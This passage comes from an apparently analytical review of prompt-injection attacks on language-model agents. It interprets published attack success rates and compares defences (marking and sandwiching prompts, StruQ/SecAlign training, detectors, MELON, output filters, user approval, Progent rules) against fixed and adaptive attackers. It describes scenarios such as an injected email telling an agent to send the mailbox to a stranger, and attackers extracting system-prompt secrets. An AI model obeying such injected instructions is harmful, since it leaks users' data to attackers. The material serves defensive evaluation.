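Real cases surely vary more gradually, and the fit doesn't prove that any case is immune. But it suggests that the 4.7% combines soft cases, where an attacker would need about 13 attempts on average, with hard ones, where a hundred might achieve nothing. An operator cannot tell from the combined rate which kind of case their own service resembles.

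Attackers could exceed the 63% success rate. Gray Swan drew the attacks from a pool that human experts had refined against many models, and selected those that worked on several of them. The hundred attempts therefore measure how well an attacker does by persisting with existing attacks more than by revising them against Opus 4.5. Anthropic expects determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses to do better.

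Narisetty and colleagues attribute the same three figures to a test of coding agents. That appears to be a mistake, because the system card's coding test allowed either 1 or 200 attempts and produced much lower rates for Opus 4.5. That test used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that does revise its attacks. Shade also attacked the models while they operated a computer through its screen. These are the results without extra safeguards. "Extended thinking" is a setting in which the model reasons for longer.

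| Model and setting | Coding, 1 attempt | Coding, 200 attempts | Computer use, 1 attempt | Computer use, 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Opus 4.5, standard | 0.7% | 17.5% | 0.7% | 28.6% |
| Sonnet 4.5, extended thinking | 17.7% | 70.0% | 14.2% | 85.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5, standard | 29.9% | 87.5% | 28.4% | 85.7% |

If each attempt against Opus 4.5 on standard settings had a 0.7% chance of success in every coding case, attacks would have succeeded in about 75% of cases within 200 attempts. The actual figure was 17.5%, so here too the successes clustered in a minority of cases, even though the attacker could learn from failures.

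The computer-use percentages after 200 attempts are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the test had only 14 scenarios. A difference of one scenario would then explain why Sonnet 4.5's rate after 200 attempts, reported elsewhere in the card, oddly rose from 85.7% to 92.9% with Anthropic's safeguards switched on. So small a test would also limit what can be concluded from the zeros for Opus 4.5. Anthropic says that the model had "fully saturated" the test and that the company would develop stronger attacks. VentureBeat later reported rates for the next version, Opus 4.6, of 0% in a constrained coding environment but 78.6% by the 200th attempt in a graphical interface without safeguards.

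A success rate calculated over individual attempts can also hide how many environments the attacker eventually broke into. For its browser extension, Anthropic gave an attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported that 1.4% of all attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. Suppose there were 30 environments and 3,000 attacks, of which 42 succeeded. The rate would be 1.4% if all 42 successes fell in one environment, which would reassure an operator, but also if the attacker had broken into every environment at least once.

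### Rates for current models

Developers' more recent figures are much lower, but they come from different tests.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol (October 2026) | OpenAI's indirect injection test | Not stated | 2.87% |
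| GPT-6 Luna (October 2026) | OpenAI's indirect injection test | Not stated | 4.20% |

The Claude figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which also reports a rate of 5.5% on the general test for the previous model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released newer models, and in September it described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust so far on an external indirect-injection benchmark.

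No attack succeeded against browser agents in the 129 scenarios, which is a good result but weaker than the headline's "may have solved". Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a browser agent will meet, a true success rate as high as 2.3% would produce no successes about one time in twenty. The sample is not random, because attackers will look for whatever the scenarios left out.

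*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) takes the OpenAI figures second-hand from a blog's reading of OpenAI's system card. The table is based on the assumption that the score is the share of attacks the model resisted. In a related test, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks. The earlier GPT-5.6 had a similar weakness with outside content. According to the security company NeuralTrust, GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score against known attacks that arrived through connected services, but only 0.910 on a harder set involving search and function calls. An operator whose agent uses tools should go by the 0.910 score.

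Opus 5's 2.0% and Sol's 2.87% can't be used to rank the two models, because the attacks differ and OpenAI's figure for Sol may be for single attempts. If it is, Sol's rate over fifteen attempts could be anywhere from 2.87% to 35%, depending on how the successes cluster, and higher if the attacker learns between attempts.

The evidence on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon comes from another company, PromptArmor. It says its benchmark *FrontierBreach*, built around office work such as analysing a bond portfolio, is the only one known to have succeeded against that model. If so, a zero success rate on any other benchmark is weak evidence that Gemini is safe, because at least one set of attacks gets through. PromptArmor sells AI risk services and has an interest in showing that its attacks are the strongest.

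### Tests in which the adversary answers back

Microsoft ran a public competition, LLMail-Inject, from December 2024 to February 2025. Contestants attacked a simulated email assistant that could read a user's messages and send new ones. They could only send the user an email, as any stranger could, and had to make the assistant take a specific action that the user had not requested. In some scenarios, they also had to get the assistant to retrieve their email, which it did not do by default.

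Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* explains that contestants knew which defences they faced. The challenge tested four defences, and a fifth set-up that combined them all, each on two models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini. Every combination of scenario, model and defence was a separate level. The 224 teams made 370,724 submissions, or about 1,650 per team.

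The two leading teams solved 36 levels each, and the next two solved 35. Since each scenario had ten levels, the leaders must have succeeded in at least four scenarios, against most or all of the defences. The winner worked alone and could not read the assistant's replies. He or she remarked that a real attacker could read them by testing on their own account first, so in that respect the contest was harder than a real attack. The prize fund was only $10,000, and both models are now old.

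The number of submissions is a poor basis for a success rate because it includes drafts and near-repeats, and a team that succeeds after a thousand tries has still broken the defence. The number of levels that someone eventually solved matters more to a defender.

Microsoft opened a second round in March 2025, inviting people to attack stronger defences that included a blocklist designed to stop the first round's successful emails and paraphrases of them. Replaying the old emails would have produced an excellent score, but it would mostly have measured the blocklist.

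*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) is a benchmark that replaces the human contestants with language models. In each of its 21 scenarios, an attacking model sees the defending model's earlier responses and can change its approach, for up to 15 rounds. The defending model treats each round as a new conversation. This resembles a service that handles every request separately, but it prevents the defender from using earlier rounds to recognise an attack.

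Attackers succeeded in 0% to 1% of contests on their first turn and in 8.3% to 19.0% over 15 rounds, with the same scenarios, models and scoring. Fifteen independent tries at 1% each would succeed about 14% of the time, so attackers may have improved over the rounds in the case with the highest rate. The evidence is weak because each defender faced 315 contests, so a first-turn rate of 1% is about three successes.

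Three different attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. A test with a single automated attacker can therefore miss more than half of the attacks a more varied group would find.

Average success rates also hid large differences between scenarios. Overall, attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4, rates that Jain and colleagues treat as equivalent. But in one scenario, attackers beat Claude 60% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 7%. With about 15 contests per model in a scenario, Claude's true rate there could be anywhere from 36% to 80%, but even the low end is well above its average. The models' rankings agreed poorly from one scenario to the next (0.21 on a scale where 1 is full agreement), so the model with the best average may be one of the worst for a particular operator's use.

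### Reading a claimed rate

Five details decide whether a published rate applies to a given service.

- **Attempts allowed.** A rate needs both the number of attempts and the unit it counts, whether single attacks or cases in which any attack worked. The right number depends on the service. A shop can block a user after a few suspicious messages, but the author of a hostile web page gets another try whenever anyone's request retrieves it.
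- **The attacker's knowledge.** The most informative tests tell the attacker which defence is in place and let them see at least whether each attempt worked. A rate from attackers who knew nothing about the defence may last only until someone studies it.
- **Loss of usefulness.** The report should give the share of ordinary tasks completed with and without the defence. If a defence reduces that share from 85% to 70%, a service with 10,000 requests a day fails 1,500 more of them, attacked or not.
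- **False alarms.** Injections are rare in most traffic, so small error rates produce many mistakes. Khodayari and colleagues found one at about one web address in 124,000. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean pages would raise roughly 1,240 false alarms for each real injection at that frequency.
- **Who ran the test.** Model developers benefit from low rates and security companies from high ones. It also matters who judged success, and with which safeguards. Anthropic had another Claude model grade its browser test, and says the grader sometimes counts a failed attack as a success but almost never misses a real one. Some of the safeguards in that test belong to the browser extension, so an operator who calls the same model through the API should look at the rate without them, which was 8.0% instead of 1.4%.

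## Defences that rely on the model: instructions, training and detectors

An operator can try to stop prompt injection by adding instructions to the prompt, training the model to resist injected text, or running a separate detector. All three depend on a model's judgement and on assumptions about what injected text looks like or how models respond to it. Many of these defences scored almost perfectly on static tests but failed against attackers who adapted.

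### Marking and repeating text in the prompt

The easiest defence to add changes only the prompt. The shop's server can put tags around each product review and add a line to the system prompt saying that text between the tags is data and that the model must not follow any instructions in it. Spotlighting also alters the untrusted text itself, so that signs of its origin appear throughout.

The server can also repeat the user's question after the retrieved text, so that the last instruction in the prompt comes from the user. Developers call this the sandwich defence. Repeating the customer's 50-token message costs $0.00015 at the illustrative input price, or $1.50 a day for the 10,000 calls that cost $135 in total.

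These methods rely on the model following the operator's description of a text even when the text contradicts it. Ye and colleagues' findings on role labels give reason to doubt that it will.

Even against fixed attacks, these methods give only partial protection. In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) tested several of them with Llama-3.1-70B on questions about short passages. Averaged over five attacks, the success rate was 70% with no defence, 57% with a simple form of Spotlighting, 43% with a warning before the passage, and 29% with the sandwich defence, which puts a reminder after the passage. On documents of about 4,000 words, the rate with the warning rose to 81%, slightly worse than with no defence, while the rate with the sandwich defence was 25%. These results favour putting the reminder after the text when documents are long.

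### Training the model to rank its sources

Developers can also fine-tune a model to follow higher-priority instructions, such as the system prompt, when lower-priority text conflicts with them. This method is called the instruction hierarchy. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI used it in GPT-4o mini.

StruQ, short for "structured queries", changes both the input format and the model. The server puts the instruction and the data in separate sections, divided by reserved tokens, and removes those tokens from any untrusted text so that outsiders cannot insert them. The developers fine-tune the model on examples with and without injections, in which the correct response always follows the instruction in the instruction section and ignores any in the data.

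SecAlign trains the model on pairs of good and bad responses. If a review contains an injected command, the good response answers the customer's question and the bad one obeys the command. Training uses direct preference optimisation, which makes the good response more likely relative to the bad one.

All three methods depend on the model generalising from the injections in its training data to injections it has never seen. They also require being able to train the model, so an operator who rents a closed model mostly has to accept whatever training the provider has done.

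### Detectors before or beside the model

A detector checks untrusted text for injections. If it finds one, it blocks the text or stops the agent. Meta's Prompt Guard is a small classifier trained on examples of attacks and ordinary text. It gives each text a score, and the operator blocks texts that score above a chosen threshold. Detection depends on injected text being recognisably different from clean text.

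A known-answer test detects injections by their effect on a model. The operator gives a detection model a simple task, such as repeating a secret string while ignoring the text that follows. If the string is missing from the output, the text has probably redirected the model. DataSentinel is a version of this test that uses a detection model fine-tuned to be more sensitive. The test assumes that an injection able to redirect the main model will also disrupt the detection model's task.

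MELON, a defence for agents, runs the agent once on the user's task and again with that task replaced by a neutral one, such as summarising the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the data, because the second run did not include the user's request. MELON depends on injected commands having much the same effect whatever the user asked for. The second run needs extra model calls, so a parcel question that normally costs $0.0195 could cost nearly twice as much.

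### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues ran the broadest test of these methods in *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the products they tested included Google's own Model Armor.

They attacked twelve defences, ten of which target prompt injection. Most of the twelve had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They used four broad kinds of attacker: programs that use a model's internal calculations, programs that learn from rewards, programs in which a language model revises earlier attempts, and people. StruQ and Data Sentinel faced a program that learns from rewards. The other eight prompt-injection defences faced both people and a language model that revised earlier attempts.

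| Defence | Approach | Earlier result | Adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the data | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the request | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| StruQ | Training | 0–4% (claimed) | Every case tested | not given |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 2% (claimed) | 96% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Classifier | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | Classifier | 26% | 94% | 72% |
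| PIGuard | Classifier | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Classifier | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Data Sentinel | Known-answer test | Almost no missed attacks (claimed) | Every case tested | not given |
| MELON | Second run | 0% | 89% | 58% |

The "claimed" results come from the defences' developers. Nasr and colleagues measured the other earlier results with AgentDojo's fixed attack. StruQ, Meta SecAlign and Data Sentinel each use their own fine-tuned model, and the other seven defences protected Gemini 2.5 Pro. The adaptive rates come from the automated attackers.

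Without a defence, Gemini completed 74% of ordinary tasks, while fixed attacks succeeded in 30% of cases and adaptive attacks in 100%. Spotlighting stopped 1% of adaptive attacks. PIGuard stopped 29%, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence. Successful adaptive attacks on these seven defences typically needed 14 to 46 attempts.

The choice of model also mattered. Against GPT-5 Mini, the same kind of attacker succeeded 75% of the time with no defence, 47% with Spotlighting, 49% with PIGuard, and between 56% and 81% with the other five defences. So some defences helped a model that was already harder to attack, at least within 800 attempts per case. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger attempt budget would have raised these rates too.

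Keeping the MELON defence secret would not have helped much when the model was Llama-3.3-70B. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one who knew exactly how it worked succeeded 95% of the time.

Human attackers did better than the programs. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which competitors did not know whether they faced a defence. Every challenge was beaten by at least one competitor. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the revising program attempted, people succeeded in all of them and the program in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the program had a single run. However, the best of the competitors who attempted all 29 still succeeded in 75%. A defence that withstands automated attacks may therefore still fail against a skilled person.

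The remaining two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, so their results are not evidence about prompt injection. Attacks on Circuit Breakers succeeded in every case.

### Tests with smaller models and more powerful attackers

A few months earlier, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had tested eight defences on 100 cases. Three were detectors, four changed the prompt or rewrote the untrusted text, and one fine-tuned the model. The attacker could see the internals of both the agent and the defence. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each defence.

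Some of the same defences had looked useful against fixed attacks. Fine-tuning cut the attacks' success rate against an agent running Vicuna-7B from 56% to 12%. A trained detector caught 61% of the fixed attacks but only 1% to 10% of the adaptive ones, depending on the agent.

These results are a worst case for an operator who rents a closed model, because outsiders cannot see that model's internals. Both models were small even by 2025 standards. Zhan and colleagues tested each defence alone and did not measure how much it interfered with ordinary tasks.

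Jia and colleagues measured that effect by comparing the models that the developers of StruQ and SecAlign had released with the original Llama-3-8B. The table gives average scores on seven language tasks, on a scale of 0 to 1. The attack columns show how well the model carried out the attacker's task, so lower is better.

| Model | Ordinary tasks | Fixed handwritten attack | Automated attack adapted to the defence |
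|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.65 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.54 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.46 |

Training nearly eliminated successful handwritten attacks, and SecAlign more than halved the success rate of the adapted attack. But on a second set of questions, the adapted attack scored 0.88 against SecAlign. The scores for the adapted attack are rough because they come from 50 cases in the first set and 25 in the second.

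SecAlign's developers had reported no successful attacks and no loss of usefulness. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to the original tests, in which the developers of both methods measured attack success mainly with a single injected instruction and judged usefulness by comparing answers with those of an older model. When Jia and colleagues compared answers with those of the original Llama model instead, a judge preferred StruQ's only 22% of the time and SecAlign's 36%.

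They also tested GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained with the instruction hierarchy. It scored 0.71 and 0.73 on the two sets of ordinary tasks, and 0.68 and 0.75 on tasks injected by a handwritten attack, so it did the attacker's tasks about as well as the user's. The training clearly wasn't enough to stop the attack, but the result can't show how much it helped, because there is no version of GPT-4o mini without that training to compare.

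Researchers often report a detector's AUC, which measures how reliably it ranks injected texts above clean ones, but a detector with a high AUC can still be useless in practice. Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.92 out of 1, yet it flagged 89% of the clean texts. Attention Tracker, which looks for changes in a model's attention patterns, had a perfect AUC on one set of questions but missed 69% of the injections there. An operator has to choose one threshold, so the rates of false alarms and missed injections at that threshold matter more than the AUC.

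### Results from 2026

Geng and colleagues, whose platform for comparing defences came up earlier, tested a newer group on 13 datasets with a small model, Qwen3-4B. PISanitizer and DataFilter remove suspicious text before the main model reads it, and SecAlign++ is a later version of SecAlign. These are some of the averages, in per cent:

| Defence | Score on ordinary tasks | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
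|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 72 | 99 |
| PISanitizer | 74 | 4 | 86 |
| PIGuard | 72 | 22 | 79 |
| Prompt Guard | 66 | 25 | 92 |
| DataFilter | 63 | 22 | 58 |
| SecAlign++ | 58 | 7 | 21 |
| Data Sentinel | 55 | 12 | 45 |
| Attention Tracker | 15 | 0 | 1 |

The defences that held up best against adaptive attacks also disrupted ordinary work the most. Attention Tracker blocked nearly all attacks, but also most legitimate requests. SecAlign++ offered perhaps the best compromise, though adaptive attacks still succeeded about one time in five. The result for PISanitizer is especially credible because Geng and colleagues developed it and had no reason to make it look worse.

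They also tested the case, described earlier, in which the attacker only wants a wrong answer to the user's own question. These attacks succeeded 81% of the time without a defence and between 44% and 81% with the defences in the table, apart from Attention Tracker, which made the model useless on that dataset.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven defences, including Spotlighting, Prompt Guard, Data Sentinel, MELON and Meta SecAlign. On Qwen3-4B, the success rate of the most successful attack on each defence averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences with very low rates in the fixed test, such as PIGuard and MELON.

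Part of that rise may come from the choice of cases. The researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases. Running every adaptive attack on all 420 would have been too expensive, so they used only 40 cases, selected because they were vulnerable. The direction of the result agrees with the other studies, but 20 points is an uncertain estimate of how much adaptation adds.

### Defences for agents that browse the web

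Agents that operate a browser also read images, so an attacker can put injected text in a pop-up or advertisement. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) tested defences for two kinds of agent. One sees only screenshots, while the other also gets a list of the page's buttons and links. The attack pages showed ordinary-looking requests that led somewhere harmful, and an attack succeeded if the agent took the final step, such as typing into a fake sign-in page or downloading a file.

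Adaptive attacks succeeded 91.87% of the time on average against ten defences for the screenshot agent, and 91.99% against eleven for the other agent. These averages are weak evidence of what adaptation adds, because fixed attacks already succeeded 92.0% and 89.3% of the time when the agents had no defence, and most of the defences barely changed those rates. The defences that did change them are better evidence.

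| Defence | Screenshot agent, fixed | Screenshot agent, adaptive | Agent with page elements, fixed | Agent with page elements, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| In-context examples | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| DeAction | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| WARD-2B (typical of the rest) | 91.5% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 92.0% |

SnapGuard looks for signs of an attack in the screenshot. Its early lead came partly from a quirk in the layout of the test pages, so its result against fixed attacks probably overstates how well it works. The in-context defence adds examples of cautious behaviour to the prompt, which helped the screenshot agent but not the other one. In DeAction, a model checks whether each action the agent proposes fits the user's task. Adapting the attacks made DeAction only slightly less effective on the second agent, but it raised false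 alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

The attacker had only ten rounds per page and used a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to revise the pages, so a better-equipped attacker might do more damage. The agents ran on the same model. When the researchers tried the finished attack pages on agents running two other models, between 84% and 95% of the attacks still succeeded on average, so an attacker may not need to practise on the operator's own service.

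Zhang and colleagues also retrained the WARD-2B detector on their attack pages. Attack success rates on the original, fixed pages fell to zero for both agents, but the share of harmless pop-ups that the detector flagged rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the screenshot agent and 76.7% for the other. The detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. The paper reports no new round of adaptive attacks on the retrained detector, so the zero success rates are not evidence that it would resist one.

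### Why operators still use them

Most injected text comes from people who have not studied a particular operator's defence, as with the mostly crude injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the open web. For such attacks, the fixed-test results are more relevant, and some are good. PISanitizer cut the success rate from 72% to 4% with no loss on ordinary tasks. Several of the web-agent defences also cut the success rate of an older set of attacks, in which the pop-up openly stated the malicious task, to almost zero.

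These defences also cover uses where nobody can write a fixed rule. Suppose the shop asks a model to summarise its product reviews, and one review contains an instruction to call the product worthless. The model calls no tool, and ordinary code outside the model can't easily check whether a summary is fair. Better training, clearer marking and a detector may be the only protection unless a person reads the reviews.

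Training by the provider is probably the most valuable of the three, because it requires no extra calls or development work from the operator. Geng and colleagues tried one simple attack on several models from 2025. It succeeded 86% of the time against Qwen3-4B, 70% against GPT-5 and 31% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The developers of current models report attack success rates of a few per cent on other tests. Differences in training don't explain all of this variation, but they make the choice of model one of the operator's more effective decisions.

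A defence that an attacker can eventually beat may still slow the attacker down, which matters if the operator can notice and block a user who keeps failing. In one challenge in Nasr and colleagues' contest, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode without a defence, and 0.4% with MELON. Results for the cheaper methods were inconsistent. With Spotlighting, the success rate fell from 10.9% to 2.7% for Grok 4 but rose from 28.8% to 43.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each comparison used a single scenario, and different people may have attempted the defended and undefended versions, so a rise doesn't necessarily mean that the defence made the model more vulnerable.

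Combining several detectors does not guarantee protection, since Nasr and colleagues got past such combinations, and each detector adds its own false alarms. A model used as a detector also costs money to run and can itself be attacked. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors a useful but limited part of a larger defence, because detectors are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

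### Newer claims of adaptive robustness

Developers of newer defences often test them against adaptive attacks, an improvement on the practice Jia and colleagues criticised. The developers usually run these attacks themselves, and the results still depend on how hard the attackers try.

RETA, proposed by He and colleagues, trains an agent to reason after each tool result about whether its next action follows from the user's task. Most detectors instead check whether the result looks like an injection. Training first rewards a simulated attacker both for succeeding and for finding new kinds of attack, so that the training examples vary. The agent then learns from these examples, with rewards for rejecting the attacker's task, completing the user's task and giving the right kind of reasoning.

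RETA kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75% on two models, and did much better than the seven older defences in the same study. The test was small, though. The averages match 7 and 9 successes in 240 trials, which would be six attacks on 40 cases each. All six attacks were automated, and Nasr and colleagues' contest showed how much automated attacks can miss. RETA's extra reasoning after every tool result also generates tokens that the operator pays for.

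Phan and colleagues take another route with MINE, which selects useful text instead of looking for attacks. The program splits the retrieved documents into short passages and represents each passage, and the user's question, as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It then looks for the set of passages S with the highest value of

relevance(S) − α · spread(S)

Relevance is higher when the average meaning of the passages is closer to that of the question. Spread measures how far the passages lie from their own average, and α sets how much spread counts. The main model sees only the selected passages. An injected instruction about something else should score badly on both terms, so the program drops it without recognising it as an attack. In tests with a small Llama model, fixed attacks succeeded 11.96% of the time when the program used relevance alone, and 0.46% of the time when it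 also used spread.

The selection step needs no extra call to a language model and did almost no harm to ordinary use. With Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy on clean short passages was 92.2% with MINE and 92.5% without it. MINE was quicker on long documents because the main model had less text to process. A request took 0.78 seconds on average, compared with 2.06 seconds for a system with a trained detector.

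Phan and colleagues then designed an attack with full knowledge of how MINE works. It succeeded 4.76% of the time on short passages and 23.20% on long documents, where the model answered only 65% of the questions correctly. They call MINE the only usable defence under this attack. That is fair as a comparison, since the sandwich defence let through 40% of the attacks on long documents and the trained detector left the model with 23% accuracy. But the 23.20% comes from one attack design on one model, and its designers also built the defence, so outside attackers with more time could well do better.

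## Defences enforced by code outside the model

Detectors, training and careful prompts all leave some chance that an attacker will mislead the model. Other defences are built to limit the harm when this happens. They use ordinary code outside the model to control what text the model sees, which functions it can request and which requests the server carries out. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls these system-level defences.

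Narisetty and colleagues trace the idea to 1970s computer security. A reference monitor is code that checks every access to a protected resource. Nobody can bypass or alter it, and it is small enough for people to verify. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the rights its job requires.

Suppose a user asks an email summarising service to summarise their three latest messages and send the summary to their manager, Dana. One of the messages comes from a stranger and tells the model to send the contents of the mailbox to the stranger's address. The model complies and outputs a tool call to send that email. Nothing has left the mailbox yet, and the server's code can still block the call.

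### Withholding tools and secrets

The easiest measure is to leave out functions the task doesn't need. If the service only shows summaries on screen, it needs no send function, and without one the server cannot carry out the instruction in the stranger's message. If the service has to send email, its developers can write a narrower function that accepts only the text and always delivers it to an address the user has saved in the settings. They can also limit the read function to three messages, which reduces how much an attack can disclose.

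A tool filter automates part of this. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, a model picks the tools the user's request will need, and the program removes the rest. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool filter on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, and successful attacks fell from 152 to 20. But a tool filter would not help in the email example, because the user and the attacker both need the send function.

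Tool filtering also fails when nobody can tell in advance which tools a task will need. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 tasks in which the agent learns its next step from something it reads, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. Agents running four different models completed 10% to 60% of the tasks without a defence, but only 1.7% to 8.3% with a tool filter, because the filter had often removed tools the tasks required.

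Least privilege applies to secrets too. The server can add a password itself when it runs a function, so the model never receives the password and cannot reveal it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues put three secrets in a system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with default safety settings on and no added defence. All three models disclosed all three secrets, Gemini and GPT-5.4 within 10 rounds of ten attacks each. The attack on Claude took 300 rounds to reach its peak.

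### Output filters for known secrets

An operator who can't keep a secret out of the prompt can use an output filter, which compares each reply with a list of protected strings and blocks any reply that contains one. The filter is ordinary code, so an attacker's prompt cannot change its rules.

In their main experiment, published in April 2026, Deep and colleagues tested nine configurations against an adaptive attacker, using Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. They scored each reply for leaks from 0 to 1, adding 0.30 for each secret it contained and smaller amounts for the assistant's name or long phrases copied from the system prompt.

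| Configuration | Round in which the leak score reached 0.9 |
|---|---|
| No defence | 9 |
| Screening of the user's message | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Tags around the user's message | 84 |
| Priority levels stated in the prompt | 247 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | 277 |
| All defences except the output filter | Not reached in 500 |
| Output filter alone | Not reached in 500 |
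| All defences together | Not reached in 500 |

The two configurations with an output filter never leaked anything that the scoring could detect. Deep and colleagues repeated those tests and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, or 30,000 in total, so 15,000 may be the count for each configuration.

The perfect score is less surprising given that the filter blocks replies containing text from the system prompt, and the scoring counts only such replies as leaks. Both would miss a secret that the model had reworded or encoded, as the researchers acknowledge. The score shows that the filter reliably works as written, even under sustained attack, but it doesn't show that no secrets leaked.

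The other defences also did better in combination than the paper's conclusion suggests. Without the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest score was 0.10. A single complete secret scores 0.30, so none of those replies contained one either. The study measured only leaks, not how many legitimate replies the filter would block. Most of its researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing and which the paper recommends.

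In the email service, an output filter could keep an API key out of summaries and outgoing messages, but it would not stop the stranger from getting the user's mail, because nobody can list in advance every sentence in a mailbox that should stay private.

### Asking a person

The server can also pause before a risky action and ask the user to approve it. In the email example, it would show the recipient's address and the text of the message, then wait for a click. The code should take the address and text directly from the tool call, because a misled model could describe the message inaccurately. A user who expected the summary to go to Dana would have a good chance of noticing a stranger's address.

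User approval works best when requests are rare and easy to judge. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many requests start approving them without reading. Approval also gives the attacker a person to deceive, not just a model. A hurried user may not notice that a stranger's address only resembles Dana's, but code that compares it with the saved address would catch the difference.

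### Progent: rules for each tool call

An operator can replace many of these questions with rules. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call. Each rule names a tool, states whether to allow or forbid it, and can set conditions on its arguments. For the email task, two rules are enough:

- allow reading email, if the number of messages is three
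- allow sending email, if the recipient is Dana

Progent applies the rules that forbid a call before those that allow one, and it blocks any call that matches no rule. The request to send mail to the stranger fails the condition on the recipient, so the server never runs it. The agent gets an error message and can still finish the summary. A tool filter could only have allowed or removed the send function as a whole.

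The operator can write permanent rules that apply to every task, but a rule that names Dana suits only this task. A language model therefore writes the task's rules from the user's request, before it has seen any email. It may propose changes later, when the agent learns something new. For example, if the user had written "my manager" and the agent had to look up the address, the model could then replace a broad rule about recipients with one that names Dana.

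These updates are risky, because the model that proposes them may have read the stranger's message. Progent therefore compares the old and new rules with a solver, a program that can determine whether one set of logical conditions always implies another. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that policy P allows, an update from P to P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy update that would allow a call the old policy blocked needs approval, either from a person or through a setting the operator chose in advance. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore shrink but not grow. This doesn't help if the original policy was too broad. For example, if it allowed any recipient until the lookup had finished, and the agent read the stranger's message before then, the harmful call would go through.

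When GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote the rules, Progent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On the ASB benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues report that the agent remained about as useful as before.

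In those tests, Progent approved every proposed expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. That makes the 1.0% more impressive as a practical result, but the guarantee about shrinking permissions did not apply. The result depended partly on how well GPT-4o wrote and updated the rules. With updates switched off, so that the agent used only the rules written from the user's request, the rate was 2.5%.

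The rate fell to zero with human approval, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who would reject malicious addresses and never allow unrestricted money transfers. Real users may be less careful. But only 6% of policy updates needed approval, so a reviewer would see far fewer requests than if they had to confirm every tool call.

### Later tests of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues repeated the AgentDojo test in June 2026 with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, which also wrote the rules. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. Their adaptive attack on the model that updates the rules succeeded 2.6% of the time.

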